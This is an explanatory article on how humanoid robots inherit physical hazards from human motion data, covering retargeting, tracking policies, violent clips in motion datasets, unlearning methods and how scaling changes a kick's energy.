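# Hazards that robots inherit from human motion and behaviour data

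## How robots learn to move from human data

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce recorded behaviour. Engineers collect examples of people moving or doing tasks, and a learning algorithm uses them to produce a policy, the function that converts what the robot senses into what it does next. Humanoid robots now walk, dance, box and carry things this way. But the people in the examples weigh and bend differently from the robot, and they could see who was standing near them. A movement that hurt nobody when it was recorded may injure someone when a robot repeats it. An inherited hazard is a danger that enters a policy in this way, through the human data it copies.

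A kick is a good movement to trace from a person to a robot's motors, because researchers often copy kicks and the harm a kick can do is obvious.

### From the performer to the reference motion

The kick is first recorded in a motion-capture studio, where cameras typically track markers on a performer's body and software fits a skeleton to them. The resulting table gives the position of the pelvis and the angle of every joint in each frame. It doesn't include speeds, which software estimates from the change between one frame and the next. *Robust Motion In-betweening* (2021), a computer animation paper, introduced a much-used collection called LAFAN1. It contains 496,672 frames from five performers, recorded at 30 frames per second, or a little over four and a half hours of motion. At that rate, a 1.28-second spin kick fills about 38 frames.

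Robots can learn human movement from video, which is cheaper than recording it in a studio. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, cut 197 training videos of national-level martial artists into 1,726 clips and reconstructed the body in each. The reconstructions had small physical errors, with bodies hovering in mid-jump and feet sinking into the floor on landing. The team replaced the faulty flight paths with parabolas before using the motions to train a robot. Even larger robots no longer need studio recordings. In *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026), a human-sized robot, the H1-2, performs a kung fu movement taken from ordinary single-camera footage.

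A robot cannot use a human performer's joint angles directly because their bodies differ in size, mass, joints, actuators and softness. These differences are called the embodiment gap. Retargeting converts the human movement into joint positions for the robot. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) retargeted 21 LAFAN1 sequences, including kicks and martial arts, to the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. Their method pairs each main part of the human skeleton with a part of the robot, aligns the two resting poses and rescales the distances. For each frame, a solver then searches for the joint angles that bring the robot's parts closest to their targets within the joints' limits, starting from the previous frame's solution. Finally, the software shifts the whole movement so that its lowest point touches the floor. The calculation uses only geometry and ignores mass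 and force. Its output is the reference motion, which the robot must follow.

### Training the tracking policy

A robot needs a tracking policy to follow reference motions while keeping its balance, because it would probably fall over if it only played them back. Developers usually train this policy with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a physics simulator, guided by a numerical reward.

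Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, set the pattern by rewarding a simulated character for resembling the reference. Their imitation reward is a weighted sum of four terms, with 0.65 of the weight on joint orientations, 0.15 on the positions of hands and feet, and 0.1 each on joint velocities and the centre of mass. Each term falls off exponentially with error. For hands and feet it is

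$$r = \exp\left(-40\sum_e d_e^2\right)$$

where $d_e$ is the distance in metres between a hand or foot and its place in the reference. If one foot is 10 cm off, the term drops from 1 to 0.67. At 30 cm it is 0.03, so almost nothing is left to earn. Training starts each attempt at a random point in the clip and cuts it short if the torso or head hits the ground, which saves the policy from spending most of its practice lying down.

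A 45 kg simulated human and a 169.8 kg simulated Atlas robot learned to imitate the same 1.28-second spin kick. The human model reached 75% of the maximum reward and the Atlas 48%. The reward did not encourage the Atlas to kick more gently, despite its greater weight.

Training is now much larger in scale and costs much less. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained one policy on 11,151 movements, using 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, in about 25 hours on a single graphics card. They varied the floor's friction and shoved the simulated robots at random so that the policy would still work on a physical robot. Policies can also perform kicks reliably in simulation. Araújo and colleagues' policies for an 8.6-second kung fu clip completed at least 99.9% of their simulated trials. According to heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting*,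 Unitree used LAFAN1 to teach the physical G1 to kick and punch, training it virtually first.

### What the motors do

On the robot, several clocks run at once. Ze, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, had a person drive a G1 live by moving, and the robot kicked footballs and pushed doors shut with its foot. Cameras captured the person 120 times a second. The policy issued target angles for the joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint turned the target into torque 1,000 times a second. A 1.28-second kick therefore involves about 64 decisions by the policy and 1,280 torque updates. The controller's rule is

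$$\text{torque} = K_p(\text{target angle} - \text{actual angle}) - K_d(\text{joint velocity})$$

The first gain, $K_p$, acts like a spring. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pulls it toward the target. The second, $K_d$, acts like a shock absorber and opposes movement in proportion to its speed, which stops the joint from overshooting and oscillating. The motor's limit caps the sum of the two effects.

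Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's standard setting for the G1's knee uses a $K_p$ of about 99 newton-metres per radian and a $K_d$ of 6.3. If the knee swings at 5 radians per second, the damping term subtracts about 32 newton-metres, so the policy has to place the target roughly 18 degrees ahead of the leg just to maintain that speed. The target is a means of producing torque, as *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit, and the joint may never reach it. If something stops the leg, the damping term drops to zero but the spring term remains, so the knee keeps pushing until the policy moves the target.

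Both papers use moderate gains calculated from the motor's properties. They set $K_p = I\omega^2$ and $K_d = 2\zeta I\omega$, where $I$ is the motor's inertia as reflected through its gearbox, $\omega$ corresponds to a natural frequency of 10 Hz, and the damping ratio $\zeta$ is 2. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also tried a stiffer, hand-picked set that other groups use. In a matched crouch on the real robot, the average torque hardly changed (4.52 against 4.53 newton-metres), but the peak rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres. The robot made the same overall movement with more wobble at the ankles, so most of the difference would not have been visible from its poses alone.

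A robot's timing can also differ from the demonstrator's. In tests described in *RoSHI* (2026), a paper on a wearable capture suit, the robot often moved faster than the demonstrator in highly dynamic motions, probably because it had to travel the same distance as the person.

### Copying actions, copying movements, copying behaviour

Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards the policy for resembling the human motion and leaves it to discover which actions achieve that. Behaviour cloning instead needs a record of what the robot sensed and which command followed, and it trains the policy to issue the same command in the same situation. A recording of a performer's kick cannot supply this, because it contains no robot commands, such as target angles for a G1's knee.

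To trace a hazard to its source, it helps to know whether a policy was trained by cloning or tracking. A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's commands. When a tracking policy learns a kick, it takes the path of the foot from the performer but learns the torques by trial and error in a simulator. Some systems combine the methods. Ze and colleagues add a cloning term to their reinforcement learning, but their policy clones a better-informed teacher policy that they had trained in simulation, not a human.

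Behaviour cloning works especially well with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time, often by having it mirror their own body. The robot logs its commands together with its camera images, so the recording contains actions. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses both motion capture and teleoperation data in one system. Its tracking policy was trained on about 700 hours of motion capture. Teleoperated tasks were used separately to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. With 300 demonstrations of putting an apple on a plate, the combined system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With 1,000 demonstrations of a harder task, carrying a soda can to a pedal bin and throwing it in, it succeeded in 6 of 10.

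Body motion data records how limbs move. Behaviour data also records choices, such as when to reach, what to reach for and how close to pass to someone on the way. Recorded driving counts as behaviour data, even though it doesn't involve copying a body's movements, because it pairs the car's sensor readings with the driver's responses, including both good and bad habits.

### What a recording leaves out

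Force is the most obvious omission from motion recordings. *ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) shows why it cannot simply be calculated afterwards. In the equations of motion, a recorded movement fixes the accelerations, which have to balance the joint torques and contact forces together. When both feet are on the ground, the movement determines the total force from the floor but not how the feet share it, and different controllers reproduce the same movement with different contact forces. To train a policy that also got the forces right, Jammot and Özdil needed floor-sensor measurements from 129 people weighing between 44 and 126 kg, and such data is scarce. A kick into empty air has no contact force to recover, and the recording does not show how hard the foot would have pressed if somebody had been there.

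Motion data also leaves out compliance, which is how far a body yields when pushed. A person can swing a leg along the same path with its muscles loose or braced, and the joint angles will be similar. A robot's compliance comes from its hardware and training instead. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoftMimic* that low gains do not guarantee compliance, because a policy rewarded for following the reference closely can still learn to resist pushes.

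Lei and colleagues point out that video shows where the body goes but not how the joints are driven. In a backflip, a human knee and a robot knee need very different torques to follow the same path. Footage also ends when the movement ends, so it gives the robot no example of what to do after a shove.

A performer kicking in a studio can see the room and would hold back if a colleague walked into the way. The motion file records the kick but not what the performer saw or knew, and the usual tracking policy could not use that information anyway. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy receives the robot's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and velocities, its own previous action and the reference motion, along with a short history of these. Luo and colleagues' policy receives nearly the same inputs. Neither receives a camera image or the position of a person, so a bystander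 within reach of the foot does not affect the inputs until the foot makes contact. A higher-level vision system can choose a different movement, but the protection then depends on that system.

The motion data also doesn't record why the performer kicked. LAFAN1 was made to help animators fill the gaps between key poses, and its kicks were studio performances. In Luo and colleagues' system, a user can type "kick left foot" and the robot responds at once. The robot has learned from motion data how to kick, but the user has to judge whether to kick at that moment.

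### Safe for the robot and safe for people

Papers in this field use "safe" to mean either that the robot is protected from falling, overheating, straining its joints or hitting itself, or that the people around it are protected. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning and defines safety as keeping physical risk within limits suited to the task and the person before, during and after contact.

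The standard training penalties belong almost entirely to the first. Liao and colleagues penalise approaching the joint limits, jerky commands and collisions between the robot's own parts. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also penalise jerky commands and joint-limit violations, and add penalties for foot slip and vertical foot forces above 300 newtons. The force penalty is meant to regulate how the feet meet the floor, not to restrain kicks. Training includes no other people, so a policy could avoid every one of these penalties and still make the robot kick a child standing nearby.

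The two senses of safety overlap. A torque limit that protects a motor also limits the harm it can do to a person, and smooth motion is easier for people to anticipate. But the overlap has to be measured. Luo and colleagues write that one way of commanding their robot gave "smoother and safer" behaviour than another, but their table compares task success, 68% against 27%. This is a real improvement in control, but it does not measure the danger to someone in the robot's way. Elsewhere, they list the lack of a formal treatment of safety among the system's limitations.

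Weight contributes greatly to the danger of a copied kick for some robots, since some full-size humanoids approach 90 kg. The G1, which is used in much of this research, weighs less than most adults. A person struck by either kind of robot feels only its effective mass, the share of the robot's inertia felt at the point and in the direction of contact. For a foot at the end of a swinging leg, this may be a small part of the total. Pagliarani and colleagues list other ways in which even a soft-looking robot can do harm: high speed, the inertia of the moving parts, a shape that concentrates the load on a small area, energy stored in springs, gravity, and a controller that responds to contact by pushing harder.

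## Violent and forceful actions in motion datasets

Kicks and punches are common in the collections of human movement that researchers use to train machines. Two widely used collections, HumanML3D and Motion-X, pair recorded movements with written descriptions. A text-to-motion model trained on these pairs can generate a new movement from a sentence such as "a person walks up stairs". *Human Motion Unlearning* (De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues, 2026) classed 7.7% of the movements in HumanML3D and 14.9% of those in Motion-X as violent. HumanML3D has about 14,600 movements and Motion-X about 81,000, so that is roughly 1,100 and 12,000 violent movements.

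Kicks make up 3.4% of HumanML3D and punches 1.7%. In Motion-X, which draws partly on web videos, kicks make up 4.9% and the use of weapons 5.0%. Motion-X also includes clips of kung fu and taekwondo.

In a preprint with the same title, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025) called these movements "toxic", meaning "violence, self-harm, or other actions that could be considered unethical or dangerous". The published paper mostly uses "violent" instead, but the percentages are the same. In both versions, a movement counted as violent if any of its descriptions contained a keyword from a hand-picked list, such as "punch", "kick" or "stab". HumanML3D has about three descriptions per movement, so a movement could be classed as violent because one annotator wrote "kicks" where another wrote "swings a leg".

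The percentages therefore measure how often people described a movement in violent words, not how fast or hard anyone moved. A gentle tap of the foot counts if somebody called it a kick, but a fast turn with outstretched arms doesn't count, even though it could do more harm in a crowded room.

### Fights that robots copy

LAFAN1, the animation dataset that Unitree used to teach its G1 to kick and punch, contains combat. *SILK* (2025), an animation paper, lists fighting, aiming and falling among the dataset's contents, along with walking and dancing. The dataset's documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 77 sequences. Three show fights, two mix fighting with sport, and in five the performer handles or aims a gun while moving. Some university motion libraries hold similar material. ACCAD's *mocap Data Male 2*, a clip list from Ohio State University, includes jabs,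 back fists, axe kicks and roundhouse kicks.

Fighting can take up a much larger share of a collection made for a robot. Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026) has 60 clips for the Unitree G1, of which 27 show karate and two show fencing. The karate clips last 11.8 of the total 30.3 minutes. Every clip comes with a tracking policy, so a user can download a karate sequence together with a controller trained to perform it.

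The company checked its clips for joint-limit violations, feet below the floor, mismatched frame counts, invalid numbers and missing files. Only the two fencing clips failed a check, because an ankle rolled slightly too far. None of the checks covered the safety of people nearby, but the document ends with a warning that running learned policies on physical robots is "inherently dangerous and can cause serious injury, death, or property damage".

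Developers have good reasons to want these clips, and they treat a kick mostly as a test of agility. During a kick, the robot has to balance on one foot while the other leg speeds up and stops, and the trunk has to turn to compensate. Learning this trains a policy to balance under large disturbances, which walking clips rarely provide. Martial arts also take the joints through more of their range. Unitree says its *LAFAN1 Retargeting Dataset* is meant to make the motion of humanoid robots "more natural". Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* listed a drop kick alongside dancing and breakdancing as examples of the smoother movement that resulted. When the G1 learned kung fu, heise online took its punches, kicks and backflips as a sign of progress in embodied intelligence.

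### Screening for what a robot can perform

When developers remove clips from their collections, it is usually because the robot can't perform them. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OMG*, combined public datasets into OMG-Data, which contains 1,174.66 hours of movement fitted to the G1 robot. They used it to train a model that generates reference motions from text, sound or a human example. A separate tracking policy carries out these motions on the real robot, so a system like this can turn a text description of a kick into a physical kick.

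The team first discarded corrupted files and clips with many missing frames. After retargeting the rest to the G1, they played each one through a simulated robot with a simple joint controller. Their test for a fall uses the height of the robot's root, which is roughly its pelvis, and its tilt from upright. A frame counts as a fall if any of these conditions holds:

- the root is below 0.20 m
- the tilt is more than 85 degrees
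- the root is below 0.35 m and the tilt is more than 60 degrees

The team rejected a clip if the simulated robot stayed in this state for more than 10 frames in a row.

Screening motion clips by pelvis height and balance removes clumsy kicks and keeps the ones that a robot can deliver. A well-executed roundhouse kick passes easily because the pelvis stays near standing height and the robot finishes on its feet. The clip fails if the robot loses its balance during the kick and ends up on the floor. Taken literally, the thresholds would also reject a harmless clip of someone lying down for a nap.

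Huang and colleagues write that the screening leaves "dynamically feasible and safe trajectories for humanoid deployment". The fall test supports "feasible", but it supports "safe" only for the robot, because the simulation contains nobody for the foot to hit. The later evaluation doesn't test safety for people either. On text prompts, the robot fell in 0.29% of trials with one version of the model and 0.78% with a larger one, compared with 1.46% to 4.98% for earlier generators. This clear improvement in balance would apply to a generated kick as much as to a generated walk.

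### Latent Code Replacement

A developer can remove violence from a model by deleting the violent clips and training the model again. This took De Matteis and colleagues about a day for each dataset. They therefore looked for a way to make a trained model lose one ability while keeping the others, which researchers call machine unlearning. Their method, Latent Code Replacement, takes about 15 seconds and needs no further training.

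The method applies to models that build movements from a fixed set of short fragments. An encoder compresses a recorded movement into a series of vectors, each covering a brief stretch of time. It then swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook:

$$k_t = \arg\min_j \lVert z_t - c_j \rVert_2$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector at step $t$, $c_j$ is entry $j$ in the codebook, and $k_t$ is the number of the chosen entry. The movement is now a series of code numbers, which a decoder can turn back into a moving body. To generate a movement from text, the model predicts such a series and decodes it.

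Some codes match recognisable actions. In the preprint, inserting code 140 into the series for a harmless prompt made the animated figure perform a high kick with its left leg. Code 344 produced a lower kick with the right leg.

Latent Code Replacement finds such codes by counting. The researchers call the violent clips the forget set, $D_f$, and all the others the retain set, $D_r$. For each code $k$ they count the clips in each set that use the code at least once, and divide:

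$$s_k = \frac{N_k(D_f)}{N_k(D_r)}$$

A code scores high if it appears often in violent clips and rarely in safe ones. The algorithm picks the codes with the highest scores, draws a safe code at random, and overwrites each high-scoring entry with a copy of the safe one, plus a little random noise so that the copies aren't identical. The model may still predict code 140 when a user types "kick", but that code now decodes to a different movement.

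Suppose a collection has 100 violent clips and 1,200 safe ones. The counts below are invented.

| Code | What the fragment looks like | Violent clips using it | Safe clips using it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | leg snaps out at hip height | 40 | 8 | 5.00 |
| B | fist drives forward | 30 | 15 | 2.00 |
| C | arm draws back | 45 | 180 | 0.25 |
| D | weight shifts to the left foot | 80 | 960 | 0.083 |

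If the developer chooses to replace two codes, they will be A and B. Code D appears in 80% of both groups, so it isn't specific to violence. Code C is three times as common among violent clips as among safe ones, and more violent clips use it than use A or B. The developer keeps it because 180 safe clips also use it, perhaps for throwing a ball or opening a door. Eight safe clips used the leg snap, and if they were dance steps, the model will perform those steps differently after the replacement.

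### How much the models forgot

De Matteis and colleagues tested the method on two text-to-motion models, MoMask and BAMM. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated movements with those of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. A lower FID is better on safe prompts, but a very low FID on violent prompts means that the model still produces lifelike violence. The target for violent prompts is therefore the FID of a model retrained without violent clips. The researchers also measured text match, which is how often a movement's own description ranks first among 32 candidates.

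They compared their method with fine-tuning, which means a little extra training on safe clips, and with three methods from image generation. ESD adjusts the model's weights to push unwanted concepts toward a safe target. UCE edits the layer that links text to motion, so that "punch someone" has the same effect as an empty prompt. RECE repeats that edit for nearby phrases. These are the results for MoMask on HumanML3D:

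| Version of MoMask | FID, violent prompts (target 16.36) | Text match, violent prompts (target 0.118) | FID, safe prompts (lower is better) | Text match, safe prompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.16 | 0.176 | 0.041 | 0.520 |
| Retrained without violence | 16.36 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.512 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.30 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.501 |
| ESD | 15.04 | 0.071 | 30.679 | 0.165 |
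| UCE | 11.86 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.497 |
| RECE | 6.95 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.493 |
| Latent Code Replacement | 15.66 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.508 |

Latent Code Replacement comes closest to retraining on both measures for violent prompts and does little damage to performance on safe ones. ESD reaches a similar FID on violent prompts but badly degrades everything else. With BAMM, Latent Code Replacement raised the FID on violent prompts from 0.96 to 7.47, a little over halfway to the retrained model's 12.67.

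Code replacement hardly worked on Motion-X, which has nearly twice the share of violent clips. MoMask's FID on violent prompts rose from 6.89 to 7.08, against a target of 9.94, and its text match fell from 0.322 to 0.317, against a target of 0.172. The paper emphasises a different measure here, the distance between the generated movement and the prompt with its violent words masked. Code replacement beat the other unlearning methods by about 16% on this measure, but the unedited model did slightly better (9.29 against 9.36, where lower is better), so a method can do well on it by changing almost nothing.

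MoMask also did worse on Motion-X's safe prompts after it was retrained without the violent clips, with its FID rising from 3.70 to 11.66 (lower is better). The deleted clips may also have helped the model learn ordinary movement, although the two training runs could have differed in other ways.

All of these numbers come from generated animation. The researchers did not run the edited models' output on a robot or measure collisions, so the results can't show whether unlearning would prevent injuries or make them less severe.

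### A punch made of harmless parts

An image shows all of its harmful content at once, but in a movement the harm may exist only in the order and timing of the poses, as De Matteis and colleagues point out. Drawing an arm back and extending it are each harmless, but in sequence and at speed they make a punch. A text description can also describe a punch without using a violent word, as in "A man pulls his arm back and then swings it forward."

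Deleting motion fragments to prevent violent actions is difficult because ordinary actions can use the same fragments. A model that loses the arm extension used in a punch may also lose the ability to reach for a shelf, but if the extension stays, the model can still use it to assemble a punch. Code replacement works less well the more codes violent actions share with other actions.

Replacing more codes does not fully solve the problem. In the preprint's tests on HumanML3D, replacing 4 codes gave an FID of 3.57 on violent prompts, and replacing 16 gave 12.86, close to that version's target of 13.64. Replacing 32 overshot the target, at 15.30, and the movements matched the harmless part of the prompts less well. The published paper includes an encouraging example in which the prompt described a man swinging his right leg back and forth. The edited model did not produce a kick, although the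 prompt contained no keyword, but a person might also make the described movement to warm up before a run.

### Subtracting violence from the weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to code replacement on similar grounds in *SafeMo*. Harmless prompts use some of the same codes, so replacing them can disturb everyday movements. Codebooks can also make motion jerky. The method in *SafeMo* works on DiP, a model that generates continuous movement without a codebook.

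They begin by making the model worse on purpose. They attach a small set of extra weights and train these to reproduce violent movements, while pushing the model away from its normal behaviour on safe ones. The difference between the weights of this bad model and those of the original, $\Delta\theta = \theta_{bad} - \theta_0$, should then represent the ability to produce violence with little else mixed in. In the next stage they subtract it:

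$$\theta_{safe} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\Delta\theta$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. A "static" version sets $\alpha$ to 1 for every prompt. In a "gated" version, a language model first checks the prompt, then sets $\alpha$ to 2 if the prompt looks unsafe and 0.05 if it looks safe.

Wang and colleagues report an FID on violent prompts 2.5 times as high as code replacement's on HumanML3D and 14.4 times as high on Motion-X. These comparisons use the preprint's figures, and the two groups define success differently. De Matteis and colleagues wanted the edited model to behave like one that had never seen violence, while Wang and colleagues count a higher FID on violent prompts as better without limit. When Wang and colleagues retrained DiP on safe clips only, its FID on violent prompts was 3.0. Their static version scored 10.3 and their gated version 31.1, both far above the retrained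 model. They acknowledge that some outputs barely move and that in others the feet slide across the floor. Motion with sliding feet would be a poor reference for a robot that has to balance.

The static version also harmed safe movements, with its text match on safe prompts falling from 0.482 to 0.335. The preprint reported a much smaller drop for MoMask after code replacement, from 0.290 to 0.287, though both of those scores are below 0.335. In a separate test on unseen safe prompts, the gated version matched the text as well as the unedited model did (0.378 against 0.376), as expected, since it subtracts only a twentieth of the difference when a prompt looks safe. The stored model can still generate violence, so the protection depends on the classifier recognising violent prompts.

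### The same kick for a ball and a person

Wang and colleagues found that the classifier was somewhat oversensitive and flagged descriptions of golf and of dancing "with crazy legs". Their examples of unsafe prompts include a person throwing something the way a quarterback throws a football, and a person who "kicks something with their left foot". The description of the kick does not identify the object, which could be a ball, so the wording alone is not enough to tell whether the action is violence or sport.

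The team's rewritten descriptions have a related problem, because they can keep much of the original action. The team used a language model to turn violent captions into friendly ones and then generated new movements to match, so that a punch became a wave. In one example, a man throws a dart overhand. The safe version omits the dart but keeps much of the throw, since the man still stretches his arm and then makes "an overhand motion with his hand".

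A foot can follow the same path at the same speed whether it kicks a ball or a person, and the harm depends on what it hits. De Matteis and colleagues accept in their ethics statement that a motion can be appropriate in martial arts training and harmful elsewhere. A developer who removes every kick from a dataset also loses the football kick and the nudge that shuts a door, both of which a teleoperated G1 has performed. A robot trained without kicks can still hurt someone by turning quickly with its arms out. Filtering text corpora for language models raises a related problem, because the same passage can be harmful or useful depending on who reads it.

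There is still a case for deletion, because a household robot has little use for a spinning back kick, and a generator that can't produce one removes a way for the robot to do harm. De Matteis and colleagues are mainly concerned with models released to the public, and they suggest publishing an edited version while keeping a full one for professionals such as animators. Unlearning can also be applied beyond motion capture. *FOMO* (2026) uses it on a video generator and cuts the average rate at which six unwanted actions appear from 96.67% to 12.50%. This could matter for robots because the capture software behind G1 Moves can extract movements from AI-generated footage. However, the six actions are running, walking, jumping, dancing, fighting and sticking out the tongue. The technique can remove any action a developer names, so someone still has to decide which ones are dangerous.

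Editing a robot's motion generator does not change its tracking policy. If that policy learned from fight clips, it can still perform a kick when the reference motion comes from another source, such as a recording or a teleoperator. To remove the ability, a developer would have to retrain the tracking policy too, and the robot might lose some of the agility that the clips were used to teach. A run-time filter that checks the robot's surroundings could instead allow a kick at a ball but stop the same kick if a child steps in the way, provided it detects the child in time.

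## What retargeting changes when a human movement is fitted to a robot

Retargeting a kick from a dataset to a robot can change how fast the leg moves, how much energy it carries and whether the feet stay on the floor. It can also add sudden movements that the performer never made. Researchers studying these changes mostly examine whether the robot will fall over, so the consequences for a person within reach must largely be inferred.

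### Fitting a pose to the robot

Araújo and colleagues tested General Motion Retargeting (GMR) on the G1, and several newer methods start from its output. After the user pairs human body parts with robot parts, GMR rotates each human part to match its robot counterpart in the resting pose. Without this correction, a robot might stand with its toes turned in.

The third step resizes the movement. One scale factor would be enough for a robot with human proportions, but few robots have them, so GMR has a separate factor for each part:

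$$p_b^{target} = \frac{h}{h_{ref}}\,s_b\,(p_b^{source} - p_{root}^{source}) + \frac{h}{h_{ref}}\,s_{root}\,p_{root}^{source}$$

Here $p_b^{source}$ is the recorded position of body part $b$, and $p_{root}^{source}$ is the position of the root, roughly the pelvis. The factor $s_b$ scales the part's distance from the root, and $s_{root}$ scales the root's travel. The performer's height is $h$, and $h_{ref}$ is the height the user assumed when choosing the factors. If the two heights are equal and $s_b$ is 0.75 for the foot, a foot that the performer extends 80 cm in front of the pelvis gets a target 60 cm in front of the robot's pelvis.

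The search for joint angles that come closest to these targets is called inverse kinematics, and GMR does it in two stages. The first solves

$$\min_q \sum_{(i,j)\in M} w^R_{ij}\,\lVert R_i^h \ominus R_j(q)\rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in M_{ee}} w^p_{ij}\,\lVert p_i^{target} - p_j(q)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } q^- \le q \le q^+$$

- $q$ is the robot's pose: the position and orientation of its root and the angles of all its joints.
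- $M$ is the list of paired parts, and $M_{ee}$ is the shorter list of hands and feet.
- $R_i^h$ is the orientation of human part $i$, and $R_j(q)$ is the orientation that robot part $j$ has in pose $q$. The symbol $\ominus$ gives the rotation that separates them.
- $p_i^{target}$ is the scaled target, and $p_j(q)$ is where the robot's part actually ends up.
- $w^R_{ij}$ and $w^p_{ij}$ are weights that set how much each error in orientation or position matters.
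- $q^-$ and $q^+$ are the lower and upper joint limits.

The second stage starts from this solution and adds the positions of all the other parts, with new weights. Splitting the search helps the solver avoid local optima, which are poses that no small adjustment improves even though a much better pose exists. Each stage takes at most ten steps per frame.

Neither stage takes speed into account, and GMR keeps the recorded timing. If the performer's foot travels 80 cm in a fifth of a second, the robot's foot has the same amount of time to travel 60 cm.

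### The same angles in the same time

If retargeting keeps the timing of a movement fixed, speed scales with the robot's size. A foot at the end of a leg of length $L$, swinging with angular speed $\dot\theta$, moves at $v = L\dot\theta$. If every length is multiplied by $s$ and the angles change over time in the same way, the foot moves at $sv$.

If a human movement is scaled to a robot of a different size but keeps its original timing, it no longer matches how a body of that size would naturally move, because gravity doesn't scale with size. Engineers compare movements at different sizes with the Froude number, $v^2/gL$, where $v$ is speed, $L$ is a length such as leg length, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Two movements with the same Froude number have the same balance between gravity and inertia, which is called dynamic similarity. If the length becomes $sL$, speed must be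 multiplied by $\sqrt{s}$ to keep the Froude number the same. Distances are multiplied by $s$, so the movement takes $\sqrt{s}$ times as long.

If the material stays the same, mass grows with volume, as $s^3$. Kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a copy with unchanged timing has $s^3 \times s^2 = s^5$ times the original energy, and a dynamically similar copy has $s^3 \times s = s^4$ times as much. The table compares a body 10% larger than the performer with one 0.74 times the performer's size, roughly a 1.3 m robot copying a 1.75 m person. All values are multiples of the performer's.

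| | $s$ = 1.1, same timing | $s$ = 1.1, equal Froude number | $s$ = 0.74, same timing | $s$ = 0.74, equal Froude number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Limb speed | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Mass | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Kinetic energy | 1.61 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The larger robot's kick has 61% more energy than the performer's, although an observer might notice only that the robot is a little bigger. Its motors need 61% more torque to accelerate the leg but only 46% more to hold it up against gravity. For a small robot, keeping the original timing reduces the danger to bystanders, since the copied kick has about a fifth of the original energy.

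A robot may be unable to perform a movement with the wrong timing, such as a jump that has been scaled down in height but not in duration. A person who spends half a second in the air rises about 31 cm. At a scale of 0.74, the reference motion rises 23 cm but still lasts half a second. A real robot that rises 23 cm lands after 0.43 seconds, so it can't stay in the air long enough to match the reference.

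Some teleoperation systems copy joint angles directly. In *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), the robot adds each change in the operator's joint angles to its own starting angle. The system multiplies hand travel by 0.4, so the robot's hands move at 40% of the operator's speed if the robot keeps up.

### Why robots are not scaled people

The fifth-power rule assumes that the robot is a scaled copy of a person, but real robots differ in several ways, including that they are often denser than living bodies. *Kinetic energy fluctuation-driven locomotor transitions on potential energy landscapes* (2023) compares an animal with a robot built to study how the animal turns itself over. The robot was 90 times as heavy and 2.3 times as dense, so it was expected to be 3.4 times as long (the cube root of 90/2.3). The paper treats the Froude numbers of the flailing legs as similar, although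 they differed by about a factor of two.

Density makes a larger difference for some humanoids. The simulated Atlas that learned a spin kick in *DeepMimic* was about 3.8 times as heavy as the simulated human. The simulated human, scaled up to that weight, would be 56% taller, or well over two metres, while Atlas is about as tall as an adult man. Its extra mass comes from metal, motors and other machinery, so a calculation based on height would miss most of it.

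Motors add another kind of inertia. The spinning part of a motor, the rotor, usually drives the joint through a gearbox. If the gear ratio is $N$, the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint, and its kinetic energy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}J(N\dot\theta)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(N^2J)\dot\theta^2$$

where $J$ is the rotor's own inertia. At the joint, the rotor therefore behaves like an inertia of $N^2J$. Doubling the gear ratio quadruples it, even though the robot looks the same and weighs about the same. The standard gain for the G1's knee, about 99 newton-metres per radian at a natural frequency of 10 Hz, implies a value of about 0.025 kg·m². This is equivalent to fixing a 1 kg weight to the shin 16 cm below the knee. Human muscles have no such rotor, and nothing in a motion recording tells the retargeting software to allow for one.

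Robots also bend in fewer places than people do. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, taught a G1 robot to flip backwards off a wall. A person's foot flexes at the arch to grip the wall, but the G1's foot is rigid and had to lie flatter against it. The team stopped rewarding the policy for copying the foot's orientation and let the hands and feet stray up to 50 cm from the reference during training, instead of the usual 25 cm.

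### Errors that retargeting adds

GMR's scaling formula shows how feet can start to slide. While a performer's foot is planted, its recorded position stays constant but the root keeps moving forward. If the leg's scale factor is 0.7 and the root's is 0.8, the foot's target moves by a tenth of the root's travel, or 6 cm over a 60 cm step. Araújo and colleagues found that a uniform scale factor for the root's movement was crucial for preventing this sliding.

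Penetration means that part of the robot passes through something solid. In one dance, PHC, an older open-source retargeting method, put the robot 60 cm below the floor. Shifting the whole clip up or down is a crude fix, because raising it to correct a single frame with a low foot can leave the robot floating in all the others.

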